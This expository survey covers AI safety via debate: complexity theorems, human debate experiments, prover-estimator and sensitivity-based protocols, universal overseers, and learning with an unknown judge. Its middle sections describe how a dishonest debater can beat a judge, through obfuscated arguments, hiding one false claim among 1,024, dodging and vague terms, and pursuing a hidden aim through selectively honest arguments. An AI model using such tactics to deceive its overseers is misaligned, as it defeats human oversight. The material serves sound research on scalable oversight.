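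The oracle can serve as a gate in a larger computation. For example, the gate might receive the description of a medical study and return whether its method is clearly flawed. If Bob disputes Alice's value for that gate, the judge asks a person that question. The judge must read the whole question, which may take thousands of bits, but the person makes only one judgement. Most debate theorems assume that this judgement is correct.

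### A comparison class with every strategy in it

Play is optimal if no other strategy could improve on it. A strategy is any rule that determines what to say after every possible history, and the PSPACE theorem puts no limit on how long the rule takes to compute. This class of strategies is enormous even for short debates. If Alice speaks first and each statement is a single bit, Bob has 2^2,046 strategies in a debate of ten rounds.

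A class this large always contains a winning strategy for the debater who defends the right answer. In the terms of the first section, this is a realizable guarantee, and the best-in-class loss is zero. But the theorem doesn't bound the excess, which here is how far a trained debater falls short of the best strategy. Most of the earlier guarantees bounded the excess but not the best comparator's loss.

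For primes of up to 1,000 bits, an honest Alice would have to know the exact number of primes in each half of the range. She has a winning strategy, but no computer could run it, because the best method that Irving and colleagues cite for counting the primes would take on the order of 2^500 steps.

Self-play, where a system trains against copies of itself, tests a debater only against the strategies that training finds. If Bob never finds the reply that refutes a certain lie, the lie wins and training reinforces it. Irving and colleagues hoped that near-optimal debaters would also try to be honest, but called this "far from a solid argument". They also described a possible cycle in which both debaters learn honesty, forget how to expose lies for lack of practice, and then find that lying works again.

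Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that even a debater playing optimally may have many honest ways to win and can choose among them to serve a hidden aim.

Irving and colleagues also warned that if Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may be able to tell lies that he can't refute. Using the same model for both debaters removes that imbalance, but some false arguments are still too hard for either debater to refute.

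### What the human debates found

*Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes how a team at OpenAI tested debate in late 2019 with people in all the roles. The questions came from the book *Thinking Physics*. One was whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. Two debaters who understood the physics argued before a judge who didn't. One debater defended the right answer and the other a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90 percent of the time after at most ten minutes.

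Free-form debates didn't work reliably, even when capable and motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions and steered attention away from their weak points. The team then made debaters break their arguments into separate claims and focus each round on one disputed claim. Dishonest debaters responded by using vague terms and deciding later what they had meant.

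To prevent that, the team let a debater question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, who couldn't know which claim the debate had since turned to. (With human debaters, a teammate could play the copy.) The team called this cross-examination too. For unlimited debaters, it expands the class of problems debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose proofs may be exponentially long.

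One dishonest tactic survived all these changes. Barnes and Christiano (2020) found in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater could often build an *obfuscated argument*, in which both debaters know there is a fatal error but neither can feasibly find it. As far as they could tell, someone could build one for every physics question they had been studying. They give example arguments but no win rates, and according to a reply beneath the post, the team hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. The experiments therefore show that people can build such arguments, but not how often AI debaters would.

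### One false claim among 1,024

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with factoring, and *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) spreads the error over more subclaims. Suppose N is a number of 2,048 bits, the product of two large secret primes, and Alice claims that N is prime. She argues as follows:

1. If N were not prime, it would have a prime factor no larger than its square root.
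2. The candidates up to the square root fall into 1,024 ranges, which Alice chooses so that each seems equally likely to contain a factor.
3. None of the 1,024 ranges contains a factor of N.

The last step consists of 1,024 separate claims, of which 1,023 are true. Bob can run a fast primality test, which proves that N isn't prime without revealing its factors. He then knows that one of the claims is false, but he can only guess which one. If he could reliably pick the right range, he could repeat the process within that range, and after roughly 100 rounds he would have factored N. Nobody knows how to do that in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer.

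Bob therefore has a 1 in 1,024 chance of picking the false claim. If he misses, Alice spends the rest of the debate defending a true claim and can't lose. An unlimited Bob would choose correctly every time, and the judge would finish with a single division, so the PSPACE theorem holds for this debate. Alice needs no special ability, because she doesn't have to know where her error is.

The trick isn't limited to numbers. Barnes and Christiano give a method that works for any false claim F. In a slightly simplified version, Alice picks a claim B whose truth neither debater knows. She then replaces F with two claims, Y, which is "if B, then F", and "if Y, then F". Together they imply F. In formal logic, an "if" claim is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, which gives:

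| | Y | If Y, then F |
|---|---|---|
| F is true | True | True |
| F is false and B is true | False | True |
| F is false and B is false | True | False |

If F is false, exactly one of the two new claims is false, and which one depends only on B. Alice can split each claim the same way with a new B, and after ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, still with exactly one false. Bob may be certain that F is false, but he can't infer from this whether any of the Bs are true, and only the Bs determine which claim is false. He could find the false claim by working out whether ten of the Bs are true, one for each round, so Alice picks Bs that he can't work out.

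Informally, Alice looks for related claims that sound like something an honest debater would say and that have about an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong. Once she has found enough of them, either she is defending something true or she has collected enough false assumptions to support her answer.

### Why the judge can't tell

An honest argument can also be long, with a conclusion that depends on every step. Suppose the judge faces an argument with 1,024 claims. Alice says they are all true, while Bob says that one is false but that he doesn't know which. Bob may be right, or he may be lying about a sound argument.

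If the judge checks 100 claims at random, the chance of finding a single error is 9.8 percent. If the argument initially had a 50 percent chance of being flawed, 100 clean checks lower that chance to only about 47 percent. A judge who sides with Alice whenever Bob can't produce an error will accept obfuscated arguments, while one who takes Bob's word that an error exists will reject every long argument, including the sound ones.

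A cleverer way of choosing which claims to check doesn't help much. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower bound on the number of queries to human judgement, counting both Bob's queries and the judge's. The bound assumes that people can be consulted only as a black box and that the claims put to them are all different. For an argument that depends on all 1,024 claims, any method that is right at least 95 percent of the time in both cases needs at least 922 queries.

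Barnes and Christiano found that honest arguments in the physics debates were often this fragile. They had unpacked less than half of two honest arguments, and each already contained around 30 claims. The largest disagreement over any final claim was between about 100 percent and 96 percent confidence. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure of a claim, a requirement they thought was probably unreasonable.

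One objection is that the judge could learn to recognise suspicious arguments. Barnes and Christiano accept this for factoring. Bob could explain that an error in a short proof is much easier to find than a hidden factor, so a failed search is good evidence for the proof but not for Alice's list of ranges. In physics, however, an expert's suspicion may come from having solved many similar problems, and the expert may be unable to pass that experience on to a judge during a debate.

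A commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggested that obfuscated arguments may be possible only in circumstances researchers can learn to identify, because such arguments have to spread their error thinly over many claims. A reply suggested that weaker versions are common, but that Bob can usually beat them by using more computation than Alice. Factoring is harder because partial effort reveals almost nothing. Nobody in the exchange offered a general test to tell the two cases apart.

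### What limited debaters can still establish

None of these examples contradicts the PSPACE theorem, which proves that an honest winning strategy exists but not that any debater will have it. Li and colleagues trace the difficulty to Bob's task in the original protocol. He has to identify which of Alice's subproblems is flawed, and this can take far more computation than Alice needed to create them.

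If the debaters can write out a whole argument, as in the circuit with a million gates, Bob can check every step and obfuscation gives Alice no advantage. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debaters limited to polynomial time can establish only what lies in *MA*, the class of problems where a polynomial-length proof convinces a polynomial-time judge who may use randomness. They had hoped debate would also let people trust arguments too long for anyone to write out.

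Some longer arguments are also safe, if a false conclusion requires many false steps. Li and colleagues give the example of a claim that holds if most of the relevant papers support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 of them do. If the claim is false, Alice must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66, so Bob has about a one-in-four chance of finding an error by checking one at random. If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, an error about a single paper could reverse the result, and Bob may have to check all 50. Later protocols, including the one in Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues' *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), build on this difference.

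Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that are small or robust enough to check in this way. They expect iterated amplification to have a similar limit, because a team of assistants can also break a question into parts that none of its members knows how to answer.

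## Debate protocols for debaters with limited computation

A debate protocol for real AI systems has to let the honest debater win with about as much computation as a dishonest one would use. The simplest way is to ban arguments too long to write out, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues do in *doubly-efficient debate*. Two later protocols allow longer arguments, but only if small errors can't overturn them.

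### Writing out the whole argument

The circuit debate in the previous section already suits debaters with limited computation. Alice writes out every step, including her predictions of human judgements, and the judge checks only the step that Bob disputes. If the computation has T steps, the honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps of work and wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge asks people a fixed number of questions, however long the argument is.

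Suppose a researcher asks whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice proposes a plan for reviewing the literature, justifies it and carries it out, explaining why she includes or rejects each study. If Bob objects to one rejection, people judge only whether Alice was right to reject that study. People judge objections only during training. Afterwards, the developers trust Alice's output unless Bob reports a flaw.

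People may disagree about whether a study is flawed, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also cover judgements that vary at random. Alice then states how likely a person is to agree with each step, and the judge polls people about the step that Bob disputes. The honest debater wins at least 60 percent of the time. The number of questions grows as K², where K measures how sensitive the conclusion is to the individual judgements. If no judgement's probability shifts by more than one percentage point, the conclusion's probability shifts by less than K points. K can be as large as T, and the method saves work only if K is well below √T. Even with K = 1, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million answers on the disputed step, although a version that the researchers checked in the proof language Lean uses different constants.

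The greater limitation is the length of the argument. Writing it is like documenting how and why every part of a program works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. If a claim rests on 99 subclaims, each of those rests on 99 more, and so on for five levels, the bottom level contains 99^5 claims, or about 9.5 billion. The judge needs to settle only one of them, but Alice has to write them all out and Bob has to check them.

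### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* returns to arguments that the debaters expand only where they disagree. Alice, the *prover*, splits claims into parts and chooses which part to pursue. Bob, the *estimator*, only gives probabilities.

1. Alice answers the main question yes or no, and Bob gives the probability that the right answer is yes. Alice receives a small payment if a random answer drawn with Bob's probability matches hers.
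2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into q subclaims. A rule that everyone knows, such as a majority vote, turns the answers to the subclaims into an answer to the claim.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, and these may depend on each other.
4. The protocol draws a random set of answers from Bob's new probabilities and applies the rule. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
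5. Alice picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat on it for higher stakes.
6. After d rounds, a person judges the claim that remains, and Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's probability was from that judgement.

Alice and Bob play a zero-sum game. The main difference from earlier protocols is that Bob doesn't have to find the flaw in Alice's argument. He is like a code reviewer who can't locate a bug in a long function but can say that it probably has one and ask for more tests.

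### Probabilities that this prover can't fault

The factoring example from the previous section shows how this defeats an obfuscated argument. Alice claims that N is prime because none of 1,024 ranges contains a factor. One range does contain a factor, but neither debater can tell which. Bob gives "N is prime" a probability of zero and each of the 1,024 claims a probability of 1,023/1,024, with exactly one of them false. His estimates are consistent, so Alice can't expect to gain from step 4. If she picks a range and says that Bob's probability is too low, she gains 1/1,024 in 1,023 cases out of 1,024 and loses 1,023/1,024 in the remaining case, which averages to zero.

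Yet Bob has given the false claim a 99.9 percent chance of being true. If neither debater knows anything about some other subclaim, Bob can say 50 percent and be 50 points off whatever the truth is. His probabilities only have to satisfy outcome indistinguishability, from the section on calibration, with small programs that can consult Alice's strategy as the distinguishers. A prover who could factor N would pick the false claim and collect nearly the full stake. So the guarantee is relative to what this particular Alice can work out, and Bob's probabilities are not reliable estimates of the truth.

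The proof that a suitable Bob exists starts with a Bob who considers all combinations of answers equally likely. Whenever a test based on Alice's strategy can distinguish his probabilities from the true answers, the proof adjusts the probabilities to remove the discrepancy. A regret bound limits how many adjustments this can take, so the final Bob is a fairly small program. But as Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can carry out this construction, because every adjustment requires the true answers. The theorem shows that a good estimator exists, and developers have to hope that ordinary training will find it.

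Guan and Hou (2026) describe the one published attempt at such training in *When Debate Fails*. They trained two copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a very small language model, as prover and estimator on questions about long passages of text, with a stronger model in place of the human judge. The agents settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient-based training learns. They may be right, but their experiment is weak evidence about larger models because the estimator sometimes failed to produce a valid probability before training. They also trained the estimator to match the stronger model's verdicts, whereas in the theorem it minimises Alice's winnings.

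### Stability and the corrected theorem

An honest Alice needs protection too, because Bob could lie about the main claim and spread the error across the subclaims so that each of his estimates looks nearly right. The theorem therefore requires her argument to be *stable*. A split of a claim into subclaims is ρ-stable if, whenever each of Bob's probabilities for the subclaims is within ε of the truth, the probability they imply for the claim is within ρε of the truth.

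Suppose there is one round of splitting, ρ is 4, and the stakes are 1/16 for the opening payment, 1/4 for the consistency check and 1 for the final judgement. The right answer is yes and Alice says so, but Bob gives yes a probability of 60 percent. This saves him 0.4/16, or 0.025, on the opening payment. To pass the consistency check, his probabilities for the subclaims also have to imply 60 percent, so at least one of them must be off by 10 points. Alice picks that one and collects 0.10 at the final judgement, so Bob's lie costs him 0.075 overall.

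Now suppose the claim is true only if all 99 subclaims are true. Bob can say that there is a 40 percent chance that exactly one subclaim is false, and that each is equally likely to be the false one. The probability he gives each subclaim is off by only 0.4 percentage points, so Alice collects about 0.004 and Bob makes a net gain. This argument has a ρ of 99, which makes it far too fragile for stakes that grow by a factor of four.

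A July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem of the 2025 version by changing the definition of stability. The original definition required Bob's probability for each subclaim, given the answers to the subclaims before it, to be close to the truth. The new one uses his overall probability for each subclaim, so it also covers errors that occur together. For instance, Bob might say that there is a 1 percent chance that all the subclaims are false and that otherwise they are all true. Each overall probability is off by one percentage point. But given that one subclaim is false, his probability for the next is off by 100 percentage points, so the original definition didn't count this as a small error.

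This matters because the original theorem relied on errors shrinking by half as they passed from the subclaims to the claim. Once errors can occur together, a claim can always be at least as far off as its subclaims, so ρ can't be below 1. In the corrected theorem, errors may grow by a factor of up to ρ at every level, and the stakes grow at the same rate to compensate. It has two parts:

- *Completeness*: if Alice can answer every subclaim and her splits are ρ-stable, an honest Alice can expect at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does.
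- *Soundness*: for every Alice, there is a Bob of moderate size who limits her average payoff to 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small allowance η.

Soundness doesn't require stability. A dishonest Alice gains nothing by splitting her claim unstably, so the stability condition puts an honest Alice at a disadvantage if she has no stable argument.

With ρ = 4 and five levels, honesty earns Alice at least 1/4,096 per debate, while lying every time earns her at most η. To guarantee that honesty earns more, η must be below 1/4,096, which makes the bound on Bob's size large because it grows as 1/η². The bound also contains a factor of 2^(3q), since Bob has to represent a probability for every combination of answers. This factor is 32,768 for five subclaims and about 10^89 for 99. The theorem is therefore useful only for arguments that split into a few parts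 at a time.

The guarantee also holds only on average over questions. Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's, so the guarantee describes a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then chooses his best reply. If all but about 1 percent of questions meet each of the two conditions for completeness and η is small enough, Alice answers fewer than 5 percent of questions wrongly at such an equilibrium. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice so that training approaches this equilibrium.

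### Sampling in proportion to sensitivity

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol that handles the same class of problems without probability estimates. It uses *fractional block sensitivity*, which we can calculate for any split. We give each of Alice's answers a weight of zero or more, so that every set of errors that would reverse her conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest total weight across all her answers that meets this condition.

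In the previous section's example, a claim holds if most of 99 papers support it. If Alice says that 66 do, she must be wrong about at least 17 of them to reverse the majority, so a weight of 1/17 on each of the 66 is enough. The weights add up to 66/17, or about 3.9. Li and colleagues work with exact fractions of the papers and get 4, which corresponds to Bob's 1/4 chance of catching a lie with one random check.

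If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, each of the 50 needs a weight of 1, because a single error reverses the majority. The weights then add up to 50, which is also the number of papers Bob has to check to be sure of catching a lie.

By a standard duality argument, fractional block sensitivity equals the ρ of the corrected stability condition. One number therefore measures both how much small errors can distort a conclusion and how hard it is to find an error that reverses it. The new protocol uses it directly:

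1. Alice splits the claim and answers every subclaim. She loses if the rule applied to her answers doesn't give her answer to the claim.
2. Bob calculates the fractional block sensitivity of her answers. If it exceeds an agreed limit ρ, Alice loses at once.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and the debate moves to that subclaim.
4. After d levels, a person judges the remaining subclaim. Alice wins if her answer to it matches.

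If Alice's answer to a claim is false, her false answers to the subclaims must form a set that reverses the conclusion. That set has weight at least 1 out of a total of at most ρ, so Bob picks one of her false answers with probability at least 1/ρ. Over d levels, he picks a false answer every time with probability at least 1/ρ^d. Bob only needs to understand the structure of the argument, not which of her answers are false.

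For an argument with 99 subclaims per claim, five levels and a ρ of 4, ρ^d is 1,024, while the complete argument has q^d, or about 9.5 billion, claims at the bottom. Doubly-efficient debate can handle the same argument in principle, at a very different cost:

| Protocol | Claims Alice has to answer | Human judgements | Chance of catching a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate | at least 9.5 billion | 1 | 100% |
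| Sensitivity protocol, run once | 495 | 1 | at least 0.1% |
| Sensitivity protocol, run 4,714 times | about 2.3 million | 4,714 | at least 99% |

The new protocol greatly reduces the total work but needs thousands of human judgements to be confident about a single answer. In training, developers might accept a small chance of catching each lie, since an honest Alice with a suitable argument never loses. But they would then depend on a penalty that might follow only one in 1,024 lies.

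The reduction in work is also limited. In the theory, the number of levels usually grows with the logarithm of the question's length, so both ρ^d and q^d are powers of that length. In this example, the protocol reduces the work from N to about N^0.3. It doesn't let debaters with limited computation settle the exponentially long arguments that unlimited debaters could.

The protocol improves on prover-estimator debate in two main ways. Its guarantee holds for each question, even in the worst case, instead of on average over a distribution of questions. Honesty is also a *dominant strategy*, meaning that Alice can answer truthfully and Bob can sample by the weights without knowing what the other will do. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable and tractable because Bob no longer has to keep adapting to the current Alice, but they report no experiments.

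### Why no black-box method does better

Li and colleagues also prove that a cost of order ρ^d is unavoidable if people's judgements are a black box, meaning that debaters and judge can ask for answers but can't inspect how people reach them. The proof considers any checker that asks at most m questions, and imagines two worlds:

1. In one world, every human judgement at the bottom of the argument matches Alice's answers, so her claim is true.
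2. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, then some set of changed judgements would reverse the conclusion, yet the checker has at most an m/ρ^d chance of asking about any of them.
3. In the other world, people's judgements differ on exactly that set, so her claim is false.
4. Unless the checker asks about the set, it sees the same answers in both worlds and gives the same verdict.

A checker that is right at least 95 percent of the time in both worlds must accept at least 90 percentage points more often in one than the other. With ρ^d equal to 1,024, this gives the previous section's minimum of 922 questions. The bound applies to each argument, not just to the hardest argument in some class, so Li and colleagues call their protocol *instance optimal*.

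Doubly-efficient debate can ask a person only one question because the bound also counts Bob's own predictions of human answers. The bound therefore limits the checking side's total work, but not how much of a person's time the checking takes.

A protocol with one prover instead of two debaters still needs stability. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, use a single prover, partly because debate assumes that the two debaters are equally able and that one of them is truthful. They cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no such method can work for every computation that relies on a black box. Their own method requires the conclusion to stay the same if any small fraction ε of the human answers changes. The prover commits to a list of all the questions and answers in the computation, and the judge then checks a few of them with people. The number checked is on the order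 of 1/ε, which is a constant times 100 when ε is 1 percent. The version that needs only this many checks is secure only against a prover with limited computing power.

Chen and colleagues also describe a case where the lower bound does not apply. If the black box follows a *low-degree polynomial*, a formula regular enough that a few values determine many others, the judge needs only one query. Databases can be put into this form, but nobody has shown that human judgement can. The classical methods for opening the black box need something like the computation's source code, and Li and colleagues consider it implausible that these methods could be adapted to people.

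### True claims with only fragile arguments

Both stability-based protocols reject some true claims. If exactly 50 of the 99 papers support a claim, the claim is true, but an honest Alice who argues from those papers loses as soon as Bob calculates her sensitivity. She can win only with a different, more robust argument, which she may be unable to produce in a reasonable time. Raising the limit on ρ allows the protocols to accept more true claims, but every argument then takes more work to check.

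The worst case is an argument in which every step has to be right, such as a mathematical proof. If Alice splits a chain of 1,024 steps in half and keeps halving the pieces for ten levels, each split has a sensitivity ρ of only 2. But with a depth d of 10, ρ^d is 1,024, so the protocol saves nothing over checking every step. If a whole proof can be written in a formal language, a computer can check each step and no debate is necessary.

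Li and colleagues defend the restriction by saying that we should be suspicious of an argument that depends on many fuzzy human judgements and fails if one of them is wrong. Chen and colleagues also argue that human judgement is error-prone, so a conclusion that changes when a few answers change isn't very meaningful. Scientists apply a similar standard when they drop one study at a time from a meta-analysis to see whether the result holds.

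If people are right about each paper 99 percent of the time and their errors are independent, they are right about all 50 supporting papers only 61 percent of the time. With 66 supporting papers, the chance that they are wrong about 17 or more is practically zero. A judge who rejects the 50-paper argument therefore loses less than it seems, because checking every paper would still have left considerable doubt.

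This is a good reason to distrust the argument, but it doesn't make the claim less important or provide another way to establish it. Some claims are fragile by nature. A contract is free of costly mistakes only if every passage is, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention multimillion-dollar losses from misplaced commas. Similarly, showing that most of a program is harmless doesn't establish that it contains no backdoor, because an attacker needs only one.

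Chen and colleagues suggest adding redundancy, for example by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. If nine people each independently misjudge a passage 10 percent of the time, their majority is wrong about 0.09 percent of the time. But if they always make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong 10 percent of the time, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn that their protocol can't verify that pieces of evidence are independent. Redundancy also doesn't make a bad passage easier to find. If one of a contract's 1,000 passages is bad, Bob has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking it at random, however many people then read it.

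The physics debates in the previous section suggest that this restriction is serious, because honest arguments there were often fragile. The stability-based protocols are still better than rejecting every long argument that Bob distrusts, because they accept the robust ones. How much they help depends on how many important truths have robust arguments, and nobody has measured that.

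## Overseers who make mistakes or know less than the system they judge

Most debate theorems assume that people judge small questions correctly, but some small questions are hard. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of judging how relevant a particular experiment is to whether the next AI agent is scheming. Experts may disagree about this even when they consider it separately from the larger question, and a misjudgement can invalidate any safety assessment that cites the experiment. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues add in *Confirmation Bias* that biases can make evaluators' errors systematic.

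An overseer may also judge everything it sees correctly but not know something that the system knows.

### Universal overseers

Christiano's essay *Towards formalizing universality* tries to define an overseer that doesn't know less than the system it judges. Roughly, an overseer is *universal* if it knows whatever any computation in a given class knows. No fixed overseer could match every computation, so Christiano considers a family of overseers, A[C], whose resources grow with the complexity of the computation C. Ideally, A[C] needs only slightly more resources than C.

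The overseer's beliefs are simply its answers to questions. C's beliefs are whatever any reasonable interpretation would attribute to it. For example, a chess program's moves may imply that it expects black to win a certain line. The overseer's beliefs must then *dominate* C's from the viewpoint of a person who is deciding whether to trust the overseer. Write E for that person's expectations, E_A for the overseer's and E_C for C's. Dominance means that for every bounded quantity X, and every simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

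E[X | Φ(E_A, E_C)] = E[E_A[X] | Φ(E_A, E_C)]

Suppose an AI system proposes a design for a computer. The overseer puts the chance of a usable backdoor at 2 percent, while the system's behaviour implies 60 percent. If the overseer dominates the system, a person who learns both numbers should still believe 2 percent, because the overseer has already taken into account whatever led to the 60 percent estimate. So that person wouldn't expect an attempt to trick the overseer to succeed. It could still succeed by luck, if the system acted on an assumption that the overseer thought silly but that turned out to be true.

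The overseer must also know every fact the person knows. A debate judged by one engineer is universal for a colleague only if the colleague believes the engineer knows everything the colleague knows. Universality is therefore relative to a person's beliefs as well as to a class of computations.

The difficult cases are computations that search for a program that predicts well and then rely on it. If the program makes deductions from axioms, the overseer can follow them and conclude that the axioms are probably true because they explain the past data. If the program simulates a room atom by atom, the overseer also has to work out what the atoms imply about the people in the room. If the program does an alien calculation that happens to work, the overseer has to discover what its numbers represent. Christiano worries most about opaque computations of this last kind.

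The essay defines dominance but does not formally define "reasonable" interpretations or "simple" facts, and it contains no theorem. Christiano hopes that an n-round debate between perfect debaters would dominate any fast computation with n − 1 alternations of "there is" and "for every". For real systems, he suggests letting the debaters share weights with C or train alongside it, but he doubts that any of his suggestions would be enough without an additional mechanism.

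Iterated amplification shows why the class matters. Christiano hoped to prove by induction that each new assistant is safe. The proof would use two guarantees about the team that trains the assistant, that it performs well on average and that it never behaves malignly. The commenter who questioned his use of regret bounds objected that a well-behaved team can still miss bad behaviour in the assistant it is training, and proposed a third guarantee, that the team can detect such behaviour in any assistant from a class that includes all the later ones. The team would also have to detect any assistant in that class that lacked this ability.

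Christiano replied that detection is one of the team's tasks, so the average-performance guarantee covers it. The commenter pointed out that a team could perform well on average over many possible assistants and still fail on the actual one. Christiano answered that about half of the team's tasks would be tests of the current assistant, so a team that failed them would have a poor average. His answer removes the need for a separate guarantee only if some learnable model can do the testing well, and a universal overseer is one way to meet that condition.

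### Debaters who have to learn the judge

Even a reliable judge is hard to learn from if the debaters don't know which arguments the judge accepts. Earlier theorems took the judge as known. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, treat debate as an online learning problem with an unknown judge from a known class. Each of the T rounds works as follows:

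1. The environment poses a question.
2. One debater, the Proposer, answers yes or no.
3. The Proposer and a second debater, the Responder, take turns giving arguments.
4. Both see which answer the judge thinks the debate supports, but they never see the right answer.

Every question has exactly one answer that a Proposer who knows the judge can defend against all possible replies, and that answer is the right one. A *mistake* is a round in which the Proposer's answer is wrong, whatever the verdict.

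The usual objective is to win as many debates as possible, and a small example shows how this can go badly. The question is the same every round, and the Proposer has two arguments. After the sound one, the judge always announces the right answer. After the unsound one, the judge repeats whatever answer the Responder names. The Proposer doesn't know which answer is right or which argument is sound, so it picks one of the four combinations of answer and argument at random, keeps it until it loses, and then tries another. It loses at most 1.5 rounds on average, and no strategy has a better worst case.

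The Responder's worst case is a Proposer that starts with the right answer and the sound argument. The Responder then loses every round whatever it does, so every strategy, including always agreeing with the Proposer, has the same worst-case loss. But if the Proposer starts with the wrong answer and the unsound argument, which happens a quarter of the time, a Responder that always agrees lets it win every round. Over 10,000 rounds, the expected number of mistakes is at least 2,500, even though the Proposer loses at most 1.5 debates on average. A developer who looked only at the Proposer's win rate might see that it won every debate and miss that its answer was wrong every time.

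Lechner and colleagues replace losses with regret. Let U be the number of rounds in which the Proposer gives the right answer and arguments that no reply could refute. The Responder can't avoid losing those, so its regret is its losses minus U. A Proposer that knew the judge could win every round, so its regret is simply its losses. Exactly one debater loses each round, and there are no mistakes in the U irrefutable rounds, so

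mistakes ≤ T − U = Proposer's losses + Responder's losses − U

The right-hand side is the sum of the two regrets. In the example, a Responder that always names the opposite answer has zero regret. The Proposer then loses with every combination except the right one, and makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average.

But low regret may be impossible. In another example, the judge always announces the right answer to one special question, whatever the debaters argue. There are also infinitely many ordinary questions, and the answer to all of them is no. For each ordinary question, one of two arguments is the password, and the Responder can win if the Proposer picks the other one. The Proposer can only guess the password to a new question, so no strategy can guarantee an expected regret below T/2. A Proposer that answers the special question by tossing a coin every time also has a worst-case regret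 of T/2, so it counts as optimal. If the environment asks only the special question for 10,000 rounds, this Proposer makes about 5,000 mistakes. Debaters that cooperate make at most one, because the first verdict reveals the answer.

Lechner and colleagues describe this as a case where cooperating debaters can learn but opposed ones can't. That reading seems too strong to me, because an opposed Proposer could also remember the first verdict without increasing its worst-case regret.

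The theorem shows only that minimising worst-case regret doesn't force it to. Cooperation also depends on both debaters wanting the right answer, and researchers proposed debate because developers can't assume they do.

For cooperating debaters that don't randomise, Lechner and colleagues prove that the best possible mistake bound equals what they call the *debate learning dimension*, d. This is the largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best debaters. The adversary chooses the questions and verdicts as it goes, provided that some judge in the class could have given all those verdicts. The dimension resembles the Littlestone dimension, L, which applies to learners that are shown the right answers. But debaters are never told which of their past answers were wrong, so they have to keep a separate count of mistakes for every judge that is still possible.

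### What a few wrong verdicts cost

Suppose up to k verdicts can be wrong. An ordinary online learner that receives k wrong labels makes about k + √(kL) + L mistakes. Lechner and colleagues construct classes of judges that force debaters to make on the order of d·k mistakes. With d = L = 10 and k = 50, ignoring constants, that is about 500 mistakes for the debaters and 82 for the ordinary learner.

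The construction has one question and 4d possible arguments, or 40 when d is 10. If the right answer is no, the judge always says no. If it is yes, the judge says yes only when one particular argument is made. Each round allows two arguments, so the debaters can try all 40 in 20 rounds. If they alternate between answering yes and no, they make 10 mistakes in those rounds and then know the answer.

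Suppose the first 50 verdicts that should be yes come out as no. The debaters can't rule out a pair of arguments until they have tried it 51 times, so the search takes 1,020 rounds and alternating leads to 510 mistakes. A better strategy can lower this somewhat, but not below the order of d·k. An ordinary learner sees a label every round, so correct labels soon outnumber the 50 false ones. In this debate, evidence for yes appears only when the right argument comes up, and each wrong verdict removes one of those rare pieces of evidence.

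More rounds don't solve the problem if the judge keeps making errors at the same rate. If 0.5 percent of verdicts are wrong over a million rounds, the ordinary learner's formula gives about 5,230 mistakes, or 0.52 percent. The debaters' figure is on the order of 50,000, or 5 percent.

A matching upper bound shows that the damage is never much worse than this. The debaters run 4k copies of the best error-free strategy and give the majority's answer. A randomly chosen copy supplies the arguments, and only that copy learns from the verdict, so at most k copies receive a wrong verdict. Whenever the majority is wrong, at least a quarter of all copies are wrong but have never received a wrong verdict. The chosen copy therefore has at least a one-in-four chance of using up one of the d mistakes it can make. The expected number of wrong answers is at most 16kd, or 8,000 in the example.

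These are worst-case results, and Lechner and colleagues don't estimate d for any human judge. But a simpler example suggests that wrong verdicts can do harm even when they occur at random. In it, one of four combinations of arguments misleads the judge on every question. Debaters that choose arguments at random get a correct verdict 75 percent of the time, and by following the majority of past verdicts they make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long they play. If a random third of the verdicts are also always wrong, the share of correct verdicts falls by a third, to 50 percent. The verdicts then carry no information, and the debaters are wrong half the time.

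### One person questioning one model

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, allow for human error in a simpler setting, where one person questions one model about a fixed claim. For each check, the person needs two numbers in advance. The first, q, is the highest chance that a false claim passes if the person carries out the check correctly. The second, c, is the lowest chance that they do carry it out correctly. The review then works as follows:

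1. Start with an evidence score of 1.
2. If a check fails, reject the claim.
3. If it passes, divide the score by 1 − c(1 − q).
4. Accept the claim once the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the acceptable chance of accepting a false claim. Reject it if the checks run out first.

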